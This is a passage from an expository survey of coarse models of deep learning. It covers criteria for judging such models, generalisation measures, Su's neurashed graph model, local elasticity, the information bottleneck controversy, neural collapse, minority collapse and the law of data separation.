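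A good model accounts for more facts than it has adjustable parts. Liu compares this to data compression, in which a short theory summarizes a huge number of observations. If w_A and w_B are the same in every run, the grokking formula has one unknown constant, ln(w_A/w_B). Measuring the delay at one strength of weight decay determines that constant, and the formula then predicts the delay at every other strength. By contrast, a curve with three constants can pass through three measured losses, so that fit is not evidence for the curve. Free choices count as adjustable parts too, even if nobody calls them parameters. Neurashed has no fitted constants, but someone who drew a new graph for every puzzle could use it to explain almost anything.

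The next test is whether the model predicts something that its designer did not build in. Liu scores such a prediction as log₂(p_new/p_old) bits, where p_new and p_old are the probabilities of the observed outcome under the new and old theories. If the outcome had a probability of 90% under the new theory and 80% under the old one, the score is only 0.17 bits. With 1% under the old theory, it is 6.5 bits. Abrikosov's prediction of vortices passes this test easily, because no earlier theory of superconductors had led anyone to expect them. By contrast, a theorist who assumes a power law in the data and deduces one in the loss deserves little credit for the match, especially when rival models lead to the same law.

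A model should also predict what happens when someone intervenes. The grokking model does this for changes in weight decay. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear failure. A linear classifier assigns an input x to one of two classes by the sign of w·x, where w is now a list of weights. For one standard training method, the support vector machine, theorists can prove an upper limit on the test error that is proportional to the size of w. But multiplying w by ten after training makes this limit ten times larger without changing any classification. The size of w is a by-product of the data and the training method, and does not itself cause good or bad generalisation.

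The designer should state where the model fails. The grokking formula gives an infinite delay when there is no weight decay, yet some networks grok without weight decay. The formula therefore applies only when weight decay is what shrinks the weights. Landau's theory of phase transitions is better in this respect, because physicists can use the theory itself to estimate how close to the transition it breaks down.

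Finally, the model's rules should follow from first principles in at least one special case. The grokking model partly meets this standard. Once the network has memorised its training data, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so weight decay causes almost all the remaining change in the weights, and under gradient descent they shrink exponentially. But Liu has to assume that a generalising solution exists at w_B. Nobody has yet derived neurashed's rules even in a special case.

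Robustness is the most urgent of these seven tests, because the other six hardly matter if the phenomenon is not robust. A derivation can come later, as it did for the Ginzburg–Landau equation, which was derived from microscopic theory nine years after it was proposed.

### Thousands of networks as a test

The most thorough tests of coarse predictors in deep learning concern generalisation measures. Each measure is a single number, usually calculated from a trained network and its training data, that is meant to indicate how well the network will do on new data. A generalisation measure is simpler than a phenomenological model, which also has rules, but both are meant to predict a network's behaviour while leaving out nearly everything about it.

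Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures. They varied seven training settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout, using three values for each. They trained a network with every combination to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They stopped training each one at the same training loss, because differences in that loss could otherwise have revealed which networks generalized better. Repeating the experiment and adding a dataset of house numbers brought the total to over 10,000 networks.

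They scored each measure by rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A perfect measure scores 1, and guessing scores 0. But they noticed that a measure could score well just by reflecting a network's depth. Such a measure would score 0.36 even if it were otherwise random. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth measure then scores only 0.11.

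| Measure | Changing the learning rate | Changing the depth | Changing dropout | Average over seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.00 | −0.91 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.43 |
| Path norm | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Sensitivity to changes in the weights | 0.72 | 0.82 | −0.36 | 0.40 |
| The same, scaled to each weight's size | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

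The spectral bound, which depends on how much each layer can stretch its input, came from a theorem in which smaller values give a lower upper bound on test error. But in these experiments, networks with smaller values usually generalised worse. The path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output, did fairly well. The best measures in the table reflect how small a change to the weights can spoil performance on the training data, an idea closely related to sharpness.

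The table also shows that the unscaled sensitivity measure, which has the second-best average, tends to rank networks in the wrong order when only dropout changes. Dziugaite and colleagues argued that a theory should succeed in every setting it claims to cover. They tested 24 measures on the same two datasets, varying the width, depth, learning rate and number of training examples. Each comparison used two sets of training choices that differed in one respect, with ten random seeds for each set. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

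After about 1.6 million evaluations, all 24 measures had failed, meaning that each had at least one comparison it got wrong for every combination of seeds. This standard is harsh, since a measure could do well in hundreds of comparisons and fail because of one. Where the measures failed is more useful to know than that they all did. Most correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. One did well when the depth went from three to four but failed completely when it went from four to five, and nearly all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. Dziugaite and colleagues did not expect any measure to work everywhere and wanted to find out where each one stops working.

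Some formulas estimate test error from only the training data and the trained network. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no such formula can be accurate for all training algorithms and all kinds of data if the network is flexible enough compared with the number of examples. In one version of the theorem, the unavoidable error is about 12.5 percentage points and affects many ordinary cases. A formula can still work for a particular algorithm on particular data, so Gastpar and colleagues recommend studying specific combinations. Researchers disagree about which published measures the theorem covers, but it is a strong argument for stating a model's limits.

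By 2025 even the path norm looked unreliable. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a 50-layer network to recognise pictures of clothing and made small changes to the training method that hardly affected the test error. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm was about 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. Cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back to 100,000 or more.

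Another measure, from a branch of statistics called PAC-Bayes theory, was less sensitive to such changes but had almost the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and photographs, although the photographs are much harder to classify. Zhang and Louis want anyone who proposes a measure to report how it changes with the optimiser, the learning rate and the difficulty of the data. They would also check whether it keeps changing after the network has fitted all its training examples.

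One objection is that optimisers affect generalisation, so a good measure should respond to a change of optimiser. Zhang and Louis agree that it should if the network's predictions change too. The measure they found most reliable depends on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data. It tracks the difficulty of the data well, but it is reliable partly because it cannot account for feature learning or the choice of optimiser, both of which matter.

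Simon and colleagues emphasise predicting average behaviour, which need not involve the kind of averaging that Dziugaite and colleagues criticised. A theorist can average over random starting weights and random samples of data and still require a correct prediction for every depth or learning rate within the theory's range.

### Can a purely qualitative model pass?

Su has compared neurashed with real networks only qualitatively, so it would fail any standard that required quantitative tests. In *Qualitative Scientific Modeling and Loop Analysis*, Justus (2005) tries to answer two objections that Orzack and Sober raised to qualitative testing in biology. The first is that researchers often don't say in advance what would count as success. For example, several biologists tested a model of the sex ratio in wasps by judging by eye how well a graph fit, and they drew different conclusions from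 similar results. The second is that a qualitative test can show that a model conflicts with the data, but not how much of the data it explains. It might show that natural selection affects a trait, for instance, without showing that selection is enough to account for it.

Justus replies that the wasp model made numerical predictions, so the example shows only that the biologists should have used proper statistics. Qualitative reasoning can also be rigorous. Suppose that x and y are small departures from the equilibrium numbers of a prey and its predator, and that a, b, c and d are positive:

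dx/dt = −ax − by  and  dy/dt = cx − dy

Each species limits its own growth, predators reduce the number of prey, and prey increase the number of predators. The populations return to equilibrium if a + d and ad + bc are both positive, which they are for any positive values of a, b, c and d. An ecologist can therefore prove that the system is stable without measuring anything. If the two species are competitors, the sign in front of cx becomes negative and the second condition becomes ad > bc. The signs alone no longer prove stability, but the ecologist can work out from them that the quantities to measure are ad and bc. Justus accepts that real communities rarely satisfy the conditions for proving stability from signs alone, and that some debates cannot be settled without numbers.

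A qualitative model of deep learning can pass most of the seven tests if it rules something out. "More weight decay shortens grokking" contains no numbers, but an experiment could refute it. This prediction is weaker than the 1/γ formula because many other models would predict the same direction, and a guess would be right half the time. A qualitative model can make up for this by predicting many directions. If ten predictions are independent, the chance of guessing them all is 1 in 1,024. But the modeller has to make the predictions before seeing the results, because explaining ten known results is much weaker evidence when the model could have been adjusted to fit them.

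## Neurashed: a model with layers, training steps and data features

Neurashed is named after a watershed because its low-level features combine into higher-level ones, much as small streams meet to form larger ones. Su designed the model to reflect three characteristics of deep learning. It is hierarchical because its graph has levels, and iterative because an update rule runs after every mini-batch. It is compressive because its nodes compete, so those that respond to many training examples eventually dominate the others.

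### The graph and its scores

A neurashed graph has one level for each layer of the network it models. Each node represents a feature that the network could learn in that layer, not a single neuron. The nodes in the last level represent the classes. Edges connect each node to the features it depends on in the level below.

For a given input, every node either fires or doesn't. The input directly determines which first-level nodes fire. Each middle-level node has a firing rule, a yes-or-no function of the nodes below it. A node for cats might fire if either "cat head" or "cat tail" fires, whereas a node for a panda's head might fire only if "dark circle", "black ear" and "white face" all fire. In the last level, only the node for the input's label fires. The firing nodes and the edges between them form the input's feature pathway. Images of the same class have similar or identical pathways,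 while images of different classes tend to share low-level nodes but fewer high-level ones.

Each node F below the last level has an amplification factor λ_F, which is never negative. If a first-level node fires, its score S_F is simply λ_F. The score of a firing node higher up is

S_F = λ_F Σ S_f

where the sum runs over the nodes f that F depends on. Nodes that don't fire score zero. Each class j then gets a total called a logit, and the logits determine the predicted probabilities:

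Z_j = Σ w_fj S_f  and  p_j = e^(Z_j) / Σᵢ e^(Z_i)

Here w_fj is the weight of the connection from node f, in the second-last level, to class j.

Suppose a photograph of a cat activates the first-level nodes "whiskers" (λ = 2) and "fur" (λ = 3). These activate "cat head" (λ = 2), which depends on both, and "furry body" (λ = 1), which depends only on fur. Cat head scores 2 × (2 + 3) = 10 and furry body scores 1 × 3 = 3. Suppose also that furry body connects to both cat and dog, cat head connects only to cat, and every connection has weight 0.3. The logits are then 0.3 × (10 + 3) = 3.9 for cat and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for dog, so the predicted probability of a cat is about 95%.

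In a training step, the amplification factor λ of each node that fires for at least one example in the mini-batch increases to g₊(λ). The factors of all other nodes change to g₋(λ), which is the same or smaller. Connection weights follow the same rules, but grow only if the nodes at both ends fire. Su compares this to the neuroscientists' adage that cells that fire together wire together. The simplest versions of g₊ multiply λ by a constant or add a constant to it.

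With g₊(x) = 1.1x and g₋(x) = 0.95x, one step on the cat photograph raises the predicted probability to about 98%. The cat logit grows by a third because it is multiplied by 1.1 at each of the two levels and once more through the connection weights.

### Why small batches favour a few features

The same two rules can illustrate how neurashed accounts for the effect of batch size. In this invented example, three features occur in all, half and a tenth of the training examples, and training lasts 100 steps. With one example per step, the feature found in half the examples should fire 50 times, so its amplification factor is multiplied by 1.1⁵⁰ × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 9. With eight independent examples per step, a feature fires if any of the eight contains it, so the rarest feature fires in 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, of the steps.

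| Share of examples with the feature | Growth with one example per step | Growth with eight examples per step |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14,000-fold | 14,000-fold |
| Half | 9-fold | 13,000-fold |
| One in ten | Shrinks to 0.03 | 25-fold |

Under these rules, a feature has to fire in about 35% of training steps to maintain its strength. If each step uses one example, the feature must occur in about 35% of the data, but with batches of eight, about 5% is enough.

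Neurashed's account of batch size is meant to explain implicit regularisation, the tendency of ordinary training to find solutions that generalise even when the loss doesn't penalise complexity. Su suggests that the sparser set of features from small batches is a form of compression and helps networks generalise. Sparsity should also make the high-level features of same-class examples more alike, as in neural collapse and the law of data separation. Su's suggestion about generalisation has some independent support. In earlier experiments, image classifiers tended to be more accurate on test data if they used less of the information in the images, and Jeff HaoChen and colleagues linked sparsity to generalisation in a simple nonlinear model.

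The size of the effect depends almost entirely on g₊ and g₋, which the modeller can choose freely and vary from node to node. If firing adds a constant c and nothing shrinks, features that start at zero reach 100c, 50c and 10c with single examples, and about 100c, 100c and 57c with batches of eight. Small batches still favour common features, but the strongest is ten times as strong as the weakest instead of about 500,000 times. An experimenter could therefore test only the direction of the effect, and would first have to decide what counts as a node in a real network.

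### Growth without error

In real training, the size of each change depends on how wrong the prediction is. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, write the change in the weights θ after one example as

θ⁺ = θ − η (∂L/∂f)(∂f/∂θ)

where f is the network's prediction. For squared error, ∂L/∂f is the prediction minus the correct value, and neurashed's updates have no such factor.

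The omission matters most for features that all classes share. In neurashed, these features grow fastest because they fire at every step. But with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient for class k's logit is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These gradients sum to zero across the classes, so a feature that raises every logit equally, and therefore doesn't help tell the classes apart, gets no gradient.

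Neurashed can still classify, because shared low-level features feed into nodes that belong to one class. If there are ten equally common classes, a node specific to one class fires in at most a tenth of single-example steps. Under the multiplying rules above, its amplification factor and its connection weight each shrink to about 0.03. But if the node depends on a feature that fires every time, the 14,000-fold growth below the node outweighs both reductions, and its contribution to the logit still grows ninefold. The model therefore gets the right answer for a different reason than a network trained by gradient descent does.

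The missing error also undermines a further use that Su tentatively proposes for neurashed, which is to explain why cropping training images often helps networks generalise. Su suggests that if a cat's head and tail are each enough to identify it, cropping makes the model learn the two separately. But neurashed's rules strengthen head and tail together whenever both appear, and cropping one out only makes it fire less often. In a real network, cropping could help because a network that already recognises the head makes little error, and so learns little about the tail unless the head is cropped out. That explanation depends on the error, which neurashed leaves out.

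Another objection is that the graph contains every feature before training begins, so nothing in the model corresponds to discovering one. Su replies that the graph can contain a vast number of potential pathways, and training picks out the relevant ones. This resembles random feature models, in which the features stay fixed and only their weights change, except that neurashed's features form a hierarchy. Its representation also changes as the amplification factors change, although the graph stays fixed.

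The reply is reasonable for features that a random network already detects faintly, but less convincing as an account of feature learning in general. Random features resemble the lazy regime, in which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach found that image networks performed worse. There are also too many potential features for any graph to include them all. A node that depends on three others has 256 possible firing rules, and one that depends on ten has more than 10³⁰⁸. The modeller therefore has to choose, and choosing good features is much of what deep learning is supposed to do. Su mentions a possible extension in which the graph's connections can change.

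### Local elasticity

Neurashed does better with local elasticity, the tendency of a training step on one example to change a network's predictions mainly for similar examples. A step on a picture of a leopard should affect tigers more than brown bears. For a network with K logits z_k, Su measures the effect of a step on x at another input x′ as

LE(x, x′) = √(Σ (z_k(x′, θ⁺) − z_k(x′, θ))²) / √(Σ (z_k(x, θ⁺) − z_k(x, θ))²)

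If a training step on a leopard image moves that image's logits a distance of 2 and a tiger image's logits a distance of 1, the value is 0.5.

The original evidence came from artificial shapes and small images. He and Su trained ReLU networks to separate two sets of points in space and compared the relative effect of a step with the distance between points, measured along the shape. On two shapes, the correlations were −0.97 and −0.92. In linear networks of the same size, they were −0.48 and −0.14. He and Su also used the effects to group images without labels. This separated handwritten 5s from 9s with 89% accuracy, against 56% for a standard clustering method, but it did no better than chance on 3s and 5s, where the standard method reached 69%. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, its accuracy never exceeded 63%.

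Su later tested VGG-19, an image classifier already trained on the ImageNet collection, with 120 pictures each of brown bears, leopards and tigers. The effects tended to be larger within a class and between the two big cats. This result supports local elasticity in a realistic network but does not test neurashed specifically, since any model in which similar inputs share features would suggest the same pattern.

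In neurashed, the explanation is that similar inputs have overlapping pathways. A step on a leopard strengthens every node that leopards share with tigers, and fewer of the nodes that bears use. After reviewers asked for more quantitative results, Su added a theorem about this overlap. Suppose that at every level each class uses b₁ nodes that all classes share and b₂ of its own, that firing adds a constant, and that nothing shrinks. A step on class j strengthens all b₁ + b₂ nodes in its own pathway, but only the b₁ shared nodes in the pathway of another class i. After long training, the changes in their logits satisfy

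ΔZ_j / ΔZ_i → (b₁ + b₂) / b₁

With ten nodes of each kind, a step changes the logit of its own class twice as much as that of another class.

A similar fraction appears in a calculation for an actual network. He and Su analysed a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, and found that a step on x changes the prediction at x′ by approximately

(x·x′ + 1)/(|x|² + 1) × (hidden neurons active for both) / (hidden neurons active for x)

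times as much as the prediction at x. In a linear network only the part involving x·x′ remains. The share of x's active neurons that are also active for x′ corresponds closely to b₁/(b₁ + b₂) in neurashed. This is probably the nearest thing to a derivation of any part of the model, and it makes groups of neurons that fire together a sensible place to look for its nodes. But it applies to random weights, and so says little about which features grow during training.

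Other numerical results are less encouraging. A second theorem says that the ratio of the logit changes grows without limit if the network has enough layers. In Su's formula for these changes, this requires the number of layers to grow faster than the number of times training visits each class. Practical networks have far fewer layers than that, so the formula predicts almost no effect of depth for them. The appendix also gives a three-class example in which a step on class 1 normally affects the similar class 2 more than the dissimilar class 3. The order reverses if training has visited class 3 more than two and a half times as often as class 2. Su proposes keeping the amplification factors of some nodes constant to fix this, which shows how easily someone can adjust the model to avoid an awkward result.

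The measure has not proved very robust. In *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer image network on three classes at a time and tracked several natural extensions of He and Su's measure to multiple outputs. None of these clearly separated effects within a class from effects between classes, but a new measure based on the change in the whole predicted probability distribution did. On this measure, effects within a class stayed fairly steady during training, while effects on other classes shrank.

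Neurashed seems to predict the opposite trend. With three classes, three levels and ten nodes of each kind, Su's formula gives an effect on another class's logit that is 40% of the effect on the trained class after one round of training, rising towards 50%. The comparison is rough because logits and probabilities can behave differently. Dan and colleagues also found that in regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class, effects on other inputs grew during training. Researchers could still test the predicted time course properly.

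The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes models that assume local elasticity from the start, whereas in neurashed it follows from the overlap between pathways.

### Reproducing the information bottleneck

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning concerns the mutual information between a layer and the input, and between the layer and the label. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If there are eight equally likely inputs, split evenly between two classes, a layer that distinguishes all eight has 3 bits of information about the input. A layer that distinguishes only the classes has 1 bit, which is enough to determine the label.

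Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed the theory in 2015. Two years later Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported a fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about both the input and the label, and a much longer compression phase, in which they lost some of their information about the input. They argued that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression, and that compression explains why deep networks generalise so well.

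Su reproduced the two phases in a small neurashed graph with eight kinds of input, four in each class. At first, the second level learns to distinguish two groups within each class, so its information about the input approaches 2 bits. But the nodes that distinguish the groups fire less often than one that responds to the whole class, and their signals eventually become negligible compared with that node's. Su adds noise when calculating the information, so these weak signals no longer count and the information falls towards 1 bit.

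In the simulation, most nodes grow by about 6% when they fire and shrink by about 0.5% when they don't. The freedom in g₊ allows an exception, and one first-level node, which fires for every input of class 1, grows by only 1.6%. Under the common rule, it would presumably have outgrown the rest and dominated the level. Su doesn't explain this exception, and the exception makes the simulation weaker evidence that the two phases arise naturally from the model.

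### The dispute over compression

A year after Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's report, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, argued that the theory's main claims do not hold in general. They first reproduced the two phases in the original experiment, in which a small network with tanh activations classifies patterns of 12 binary digits. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the hidden layers gained information about the input throughout training and never lost it.

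A network with one hidden neuron shows why the activation function matters. The neuron computes tanh(wx), and the experimenter sorts its output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 to calculate the information. When w is tiny, nearly all outputs are close to zero and fall in the same few bins. As w grows, the outputs spread out and the information rises. When w is very large, almost every output falls in the two outermost bins, near −1 and 1, and the information drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading out as w grows.

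Researchers add the bins to measure information, and the network itself doesn't use them. Without bins or added noise, a tanh neuron's output determines its input exactly, so the mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs. Saxe and colleagues therefore attributed the compression largely to tanh outputs reaching their limits and to the way researchers measure information.

They also tested whether randomness in training causes compression and whether compression helps networks generalise. Tanh networks compressed just as clearly when every step used the whole training set, which removes the randomness. A tanh network trained on less data compressed while overfitting, and a linear network generalised well without compressing. In another linear network, 70 of the 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task. The network discarded information about those inputs while it was still fitting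 the relevant ones, but its total information about the input kept rising.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby defended the theory during the paper's public review. According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), they wrote that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and offered a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Another group then used its own estimator and found both phases in a ReLU counterexample the critics had suggested.

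Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the matter by training networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values, which keeps the information finite and let them calculate it exactly for a given dataset. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Only the last hidden layer compressed with tanh, and no hidden layer did with ReLU. Each side was therefore partly right, because the original compression was not just a product of the bins, but some networks do not compress their hidden layers. Of the earlier studies they listed, six had observed compression, six had not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote one of the six negative studies and also *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review that calls the findings for ordinary supervised networks inconsistent.

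Measurement is still a problem. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) studied networks whose hidden neurons are either on or off. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, and 10,000 test images are enough to estimate how often each occurs. Twenty neurons have over a million, so most images produce a unique pattern and the estimate mostly reflects the number of images. Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that many earlier measurements are unreliable, including some by Lorenzen and colleagues. This criticism applies less to the 12-digit task, which has only 4,096 possible inputs, so researchers can include them all.

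Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks within the range they considered reliable and found that late compression was common, but its relation to accuracy varied widely. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the information a layer kept and accuracy was −0.76 for one architecture and 0.78 for another. Compression therefore went with higher accuracy in the first and lower accuracy in the second. One reason may be that a layer can compress by discarding useful information as well as irrelevant detail. This variation is strong evidence against treating compression as a general explanation of generalisation, although the networks and layers were small.

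The best recent evidence for the theory comes from language models. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed the OLMo2 models through training. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters first gained information and then slowly compressed it, but the 1-billion-parameter model did not compress it meaningfully. Across 47 models from six families, those that kept more information about the output for each bit they kept about the input scored better on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. This correlation can't show that compression causes better performance. The method also compares only the directions of the models' internal representations, and Conklin and colleagues do not claim to estimate how much information those representations truly contain.

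Other recent work examines when compression happens. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites one study that found compression with ReLU when the task included irrelevant information, and another that found both the fitting and compression phases in the image network VGG16. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the measure, which makes the phases clearer, but for one type of image network the result still depends on the estimator. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) reports an argument that compression occurs only with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay or dropout. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) links the timing of compression to neural collapse, which can lag far behind fitting depending on the strength of weight decay.

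### What neurashed predicts about compression

Some networks compress and others don't, so a model that merely shows compression explains very little. It would be more informative if it predicted which networks compress. Neurashed has no activation functions, so it can't distinguish tanh from ReLU. But g₋ represents techniques that keep weights small, such as weight decay, so stronger weight decay should weaken rare features faster and increase compression. Nothnagel and Geiger found that weight decay can strengthen compression, most clearly on the 12-digit task and CIFAR-10, which is mildly encouraging.

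Neurashed also predicts that the compression phase should disappear if every training step uses the whole training set, and this prediction appears to be wrong. Every node that any example activates would then fire at every step. In Su's demonstration, almost all the nodes would grow at the same rate, none would shrink, and the dominant node in the second level would never outgrow the others. Yet the tanh networks of Saxe and colleagues compressed when trained this way. Competition between frequent and rare features may contribute to compression in other networks, but it cannot explain the compression in these.

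A modeller could restore the compression by giving the dominant node a faster growth rule. That would fit the result without predicting it. It would also weaken the explanation of why small batches give sparser solutions, because a feature's growth would no longer depend mainly on how often it fires.

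## Models of the layers: from neural collapse to springs and blocks

Neurashed is meant to cover the layers, the training steps and the data together, but most of its variables have no agreed counterpart in a real network. Other theorists model only what a classifier's layers do to its data, using quantities that anyone can calculate from a trained network. Experimenters can test these narrower models quantitatively, and one of the models predicted an effect that nobody had reported before.

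### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a network has learned to classify every training example correctly. Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho studied this period, which they call the terminal phase, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They measured the last hidden layer's representation h of each training example, and the weight vector w_k that the network uses to calculate the logit w_k·h for class k. As training went on, four things happened together:

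1. Examples of the same class got almost identical representations, so each class shrank towards its mean.
2. The class means, measured from their overall average, became equally long and equally far apart, with the widest angles possible.
3. Each class's weight vector came to point in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The network's decision became equivalent to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

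Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse. (Model collapse is a different phenomenon, in which generative models get worse by training on their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains.)

The arrangement of the means is called a simplex. With three classes it is an equilateral triangle, with angles of 120° between the means as seen from the centre, and with four it is a regular tetrahedron, with angles of about 109.5°. The limit on the angles comes from a short calculation. Suppose K vectors of length 1 have the same cosine c between every pair. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, which can't be negative, so

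c ≥ −1/(K − 1)

In neural collapse, c reaches this limit. For ten classes that means a cosine of −1/9 and an angle of about 96°.

Researchers have since found neural collapse in many architectures and datasets. It occurs in degrees, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the pattern begins to appear before the terminal phase. Its connection with generalisation is weaker than it first seemed. Papyan and colleagues reported that networks generalised better and became more robust as they collapsed, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data, or on a new task that reused the network. An 18-layer image network collapsed on its training images but not on its test images. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues, in *Inversion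 dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (2023), suggest a reason why more collapse can accompany worse performance. Features that generalise involve some overlap between classes, so separating the classes too much can lead to overfitting. Neural collapse therefore describes how a network arranges its training examples, and a model that reproduces it has not explained why the network works on new ones.

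### Peeling off the last layer

Deriving neural collapse from the equations of a deep network is very hard, because the representations in the last layer depend on all the layers before it. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, avoid this by leaving those layers out. In their model, the last-layer representation of every training example is a free variable, which can be any list of numbers as long as the average squared length stays within a limit. The model then chooses the representations h and the weight vectors w together so as to minimise the loss:

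minimise (1/N) Σ L(Wh, y)

subject to (average of |w_k|²) ≤ E_W and (average of |h|²) ≤ E_H

Here N is the number of training examples, y is an example's label, and W contains the K weight vectors. Averaging |h|² within each class first makes every class count equally towards the limit.

Fang and colleagues motivate these limits with weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so has much the same effect as capping their size. This easily justifies the limit on w, but the limit on h needs an extra assumption. Capping the weights of the earlier layers restricts which collections of representations are possible, and the set of possible collections could have a very complicated shape. Fang and colleagues assume that this set is approximately an ellipsoid. They present this assumption as a heuristic, and it makes the model phenomenological.

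When all classes have the same number of examples, they prove that every best solution of the model is a perfect simplex, with each example at its class mean and each weight vector parallel to that mean. The loss falls when an example's logit for its own class rises and its other logits fall. If the vectors' lengths are limited, only changes in their directions can achieve this, so the best solution lines up each example with its own class's weight vector and points the classes as far apart as possible.

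Recovering the simplex is a modest success. Several other groups published similar models at about the same time, with different losses or limits, and many of these also gave neural collapse. Fang and colleagues also show that the simplex disappears if they measure the size of h with any power other than the square, and they count this as support for their ellipsoid assumption. But researchers already knew about the simplex, so the result mostly shows which assumption is needed to derive it.

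### Minority collapse

Unbalanced data provided a better test. Fang and colleagues considered a dataset in which some classes have n_A training examples each and the others have only n_B, and solved their model numerically for increasing values of the ratio R = n_A/n_B. The weight vectors of the small classes moved closer together as R increased and, more surprisingly, became identical at a finite value of R. Beyond that point, the model gives all the small classes the same probability for every input, so it cannot distinguish between them. Fang and colleagues named this minority collapse.

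The effect occurs because the model's loss is an average over examples. With seven large classes, three small ones and R = 1,000, the small classes supply about 0.04% of the data. Keeping their weight vectors apart takes up some of the permitted length, and using that length for the large classes lowers the loss more.

To test this in real networks, Fang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They made three, five or seven of the ten classes large and cut down the rest. In both architectures, the weight vectors of the small classes became parallel once R was large enough. For a VGG network with seven large classes, the model predicted this threshold quite accurately at two strengths of weight decay. Stronger weight decay made the collapse happen at a smaller R, as the model predicts, because stronger decay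 lowers the limits on length.

This is probably the best prediction that any coarse model of the layers has made. The effect was new, nobody had built it into the model, and the experiments could easily have contradicted it. But Fang and colleagues took the model's values for E_W and E_H from the trained networks, so they could not have calculated the threshold before training. Their proof covers only the limit as R goes to infinity, and the finite threshold comes from numerical solutions. Some networks also needed extreme data. ResNet with seven large classes collapsed completely on CIFAR-10 only at R = 5,000, which leaves one image in each small class.

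Minority collapse matters in practice because real datasets are often unbalanced. In one experiment, Fang and colleagues kept five or six images in each small class and increased the large classes to a thousand times that size. Accuracy on the small classes fell, even though their number of examples had not changed.

A common remedy is oversampling, in which engineers show the network each rare example many times. In the model, repeating every example in a small class w times has the same effect as making the class w times larger, so enough repetition should restore the simplex. In real networks, oversampling pushed the weight vectors apart again. On Fashion-MNIST with R = 1,000 and five large classes, it raised a VGG network's accuracy on the small classes from 20% to 57%. But for a ResNet with seven large classes, accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 8.1%. Repeating the rare examples 1,000 times,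 which balances the classes completely, never gave the best test accuracy.

The layer-peeled model can't predict how much repetition is best, because it contains no test examples. Each h belongs to one training example, and the model has no rule for computing h for a new photograph. It also treats all the earlier layers as a single unit, so it doesn't describe how much each of them contributes to separating the classes.

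### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured that division of work directly. For each layer they calculated

D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺)

where S_w is the covariance matrix of the examples around their class means, S_b is the covariance matrix of the class means themselves, S_b⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S_b (a substitute for the inverse, which doesn't exist here), and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. In one dimension, D is simply the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. Two equally large classes centred at −1 and 1, each with a variance of 0.25, have D = 0.25.

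In many trained networks, D fell by about the same factor ρ at every layer:

D_l ≈ ρ^l D₀

where D₀ is the value for the raw data and D_l the value after l layers. In a 20-layer network trained on clothing pictures, ρ was 0.818. The value of D therefore halved about every three and a half layers and fell to about 2% of its original value over 19 layers. The pattern took time to develop. In a network of this depth it appeared after about 100 epochs, whereas D at the last layer did not settle until after 400, so the law appears before neural collapse is complete.

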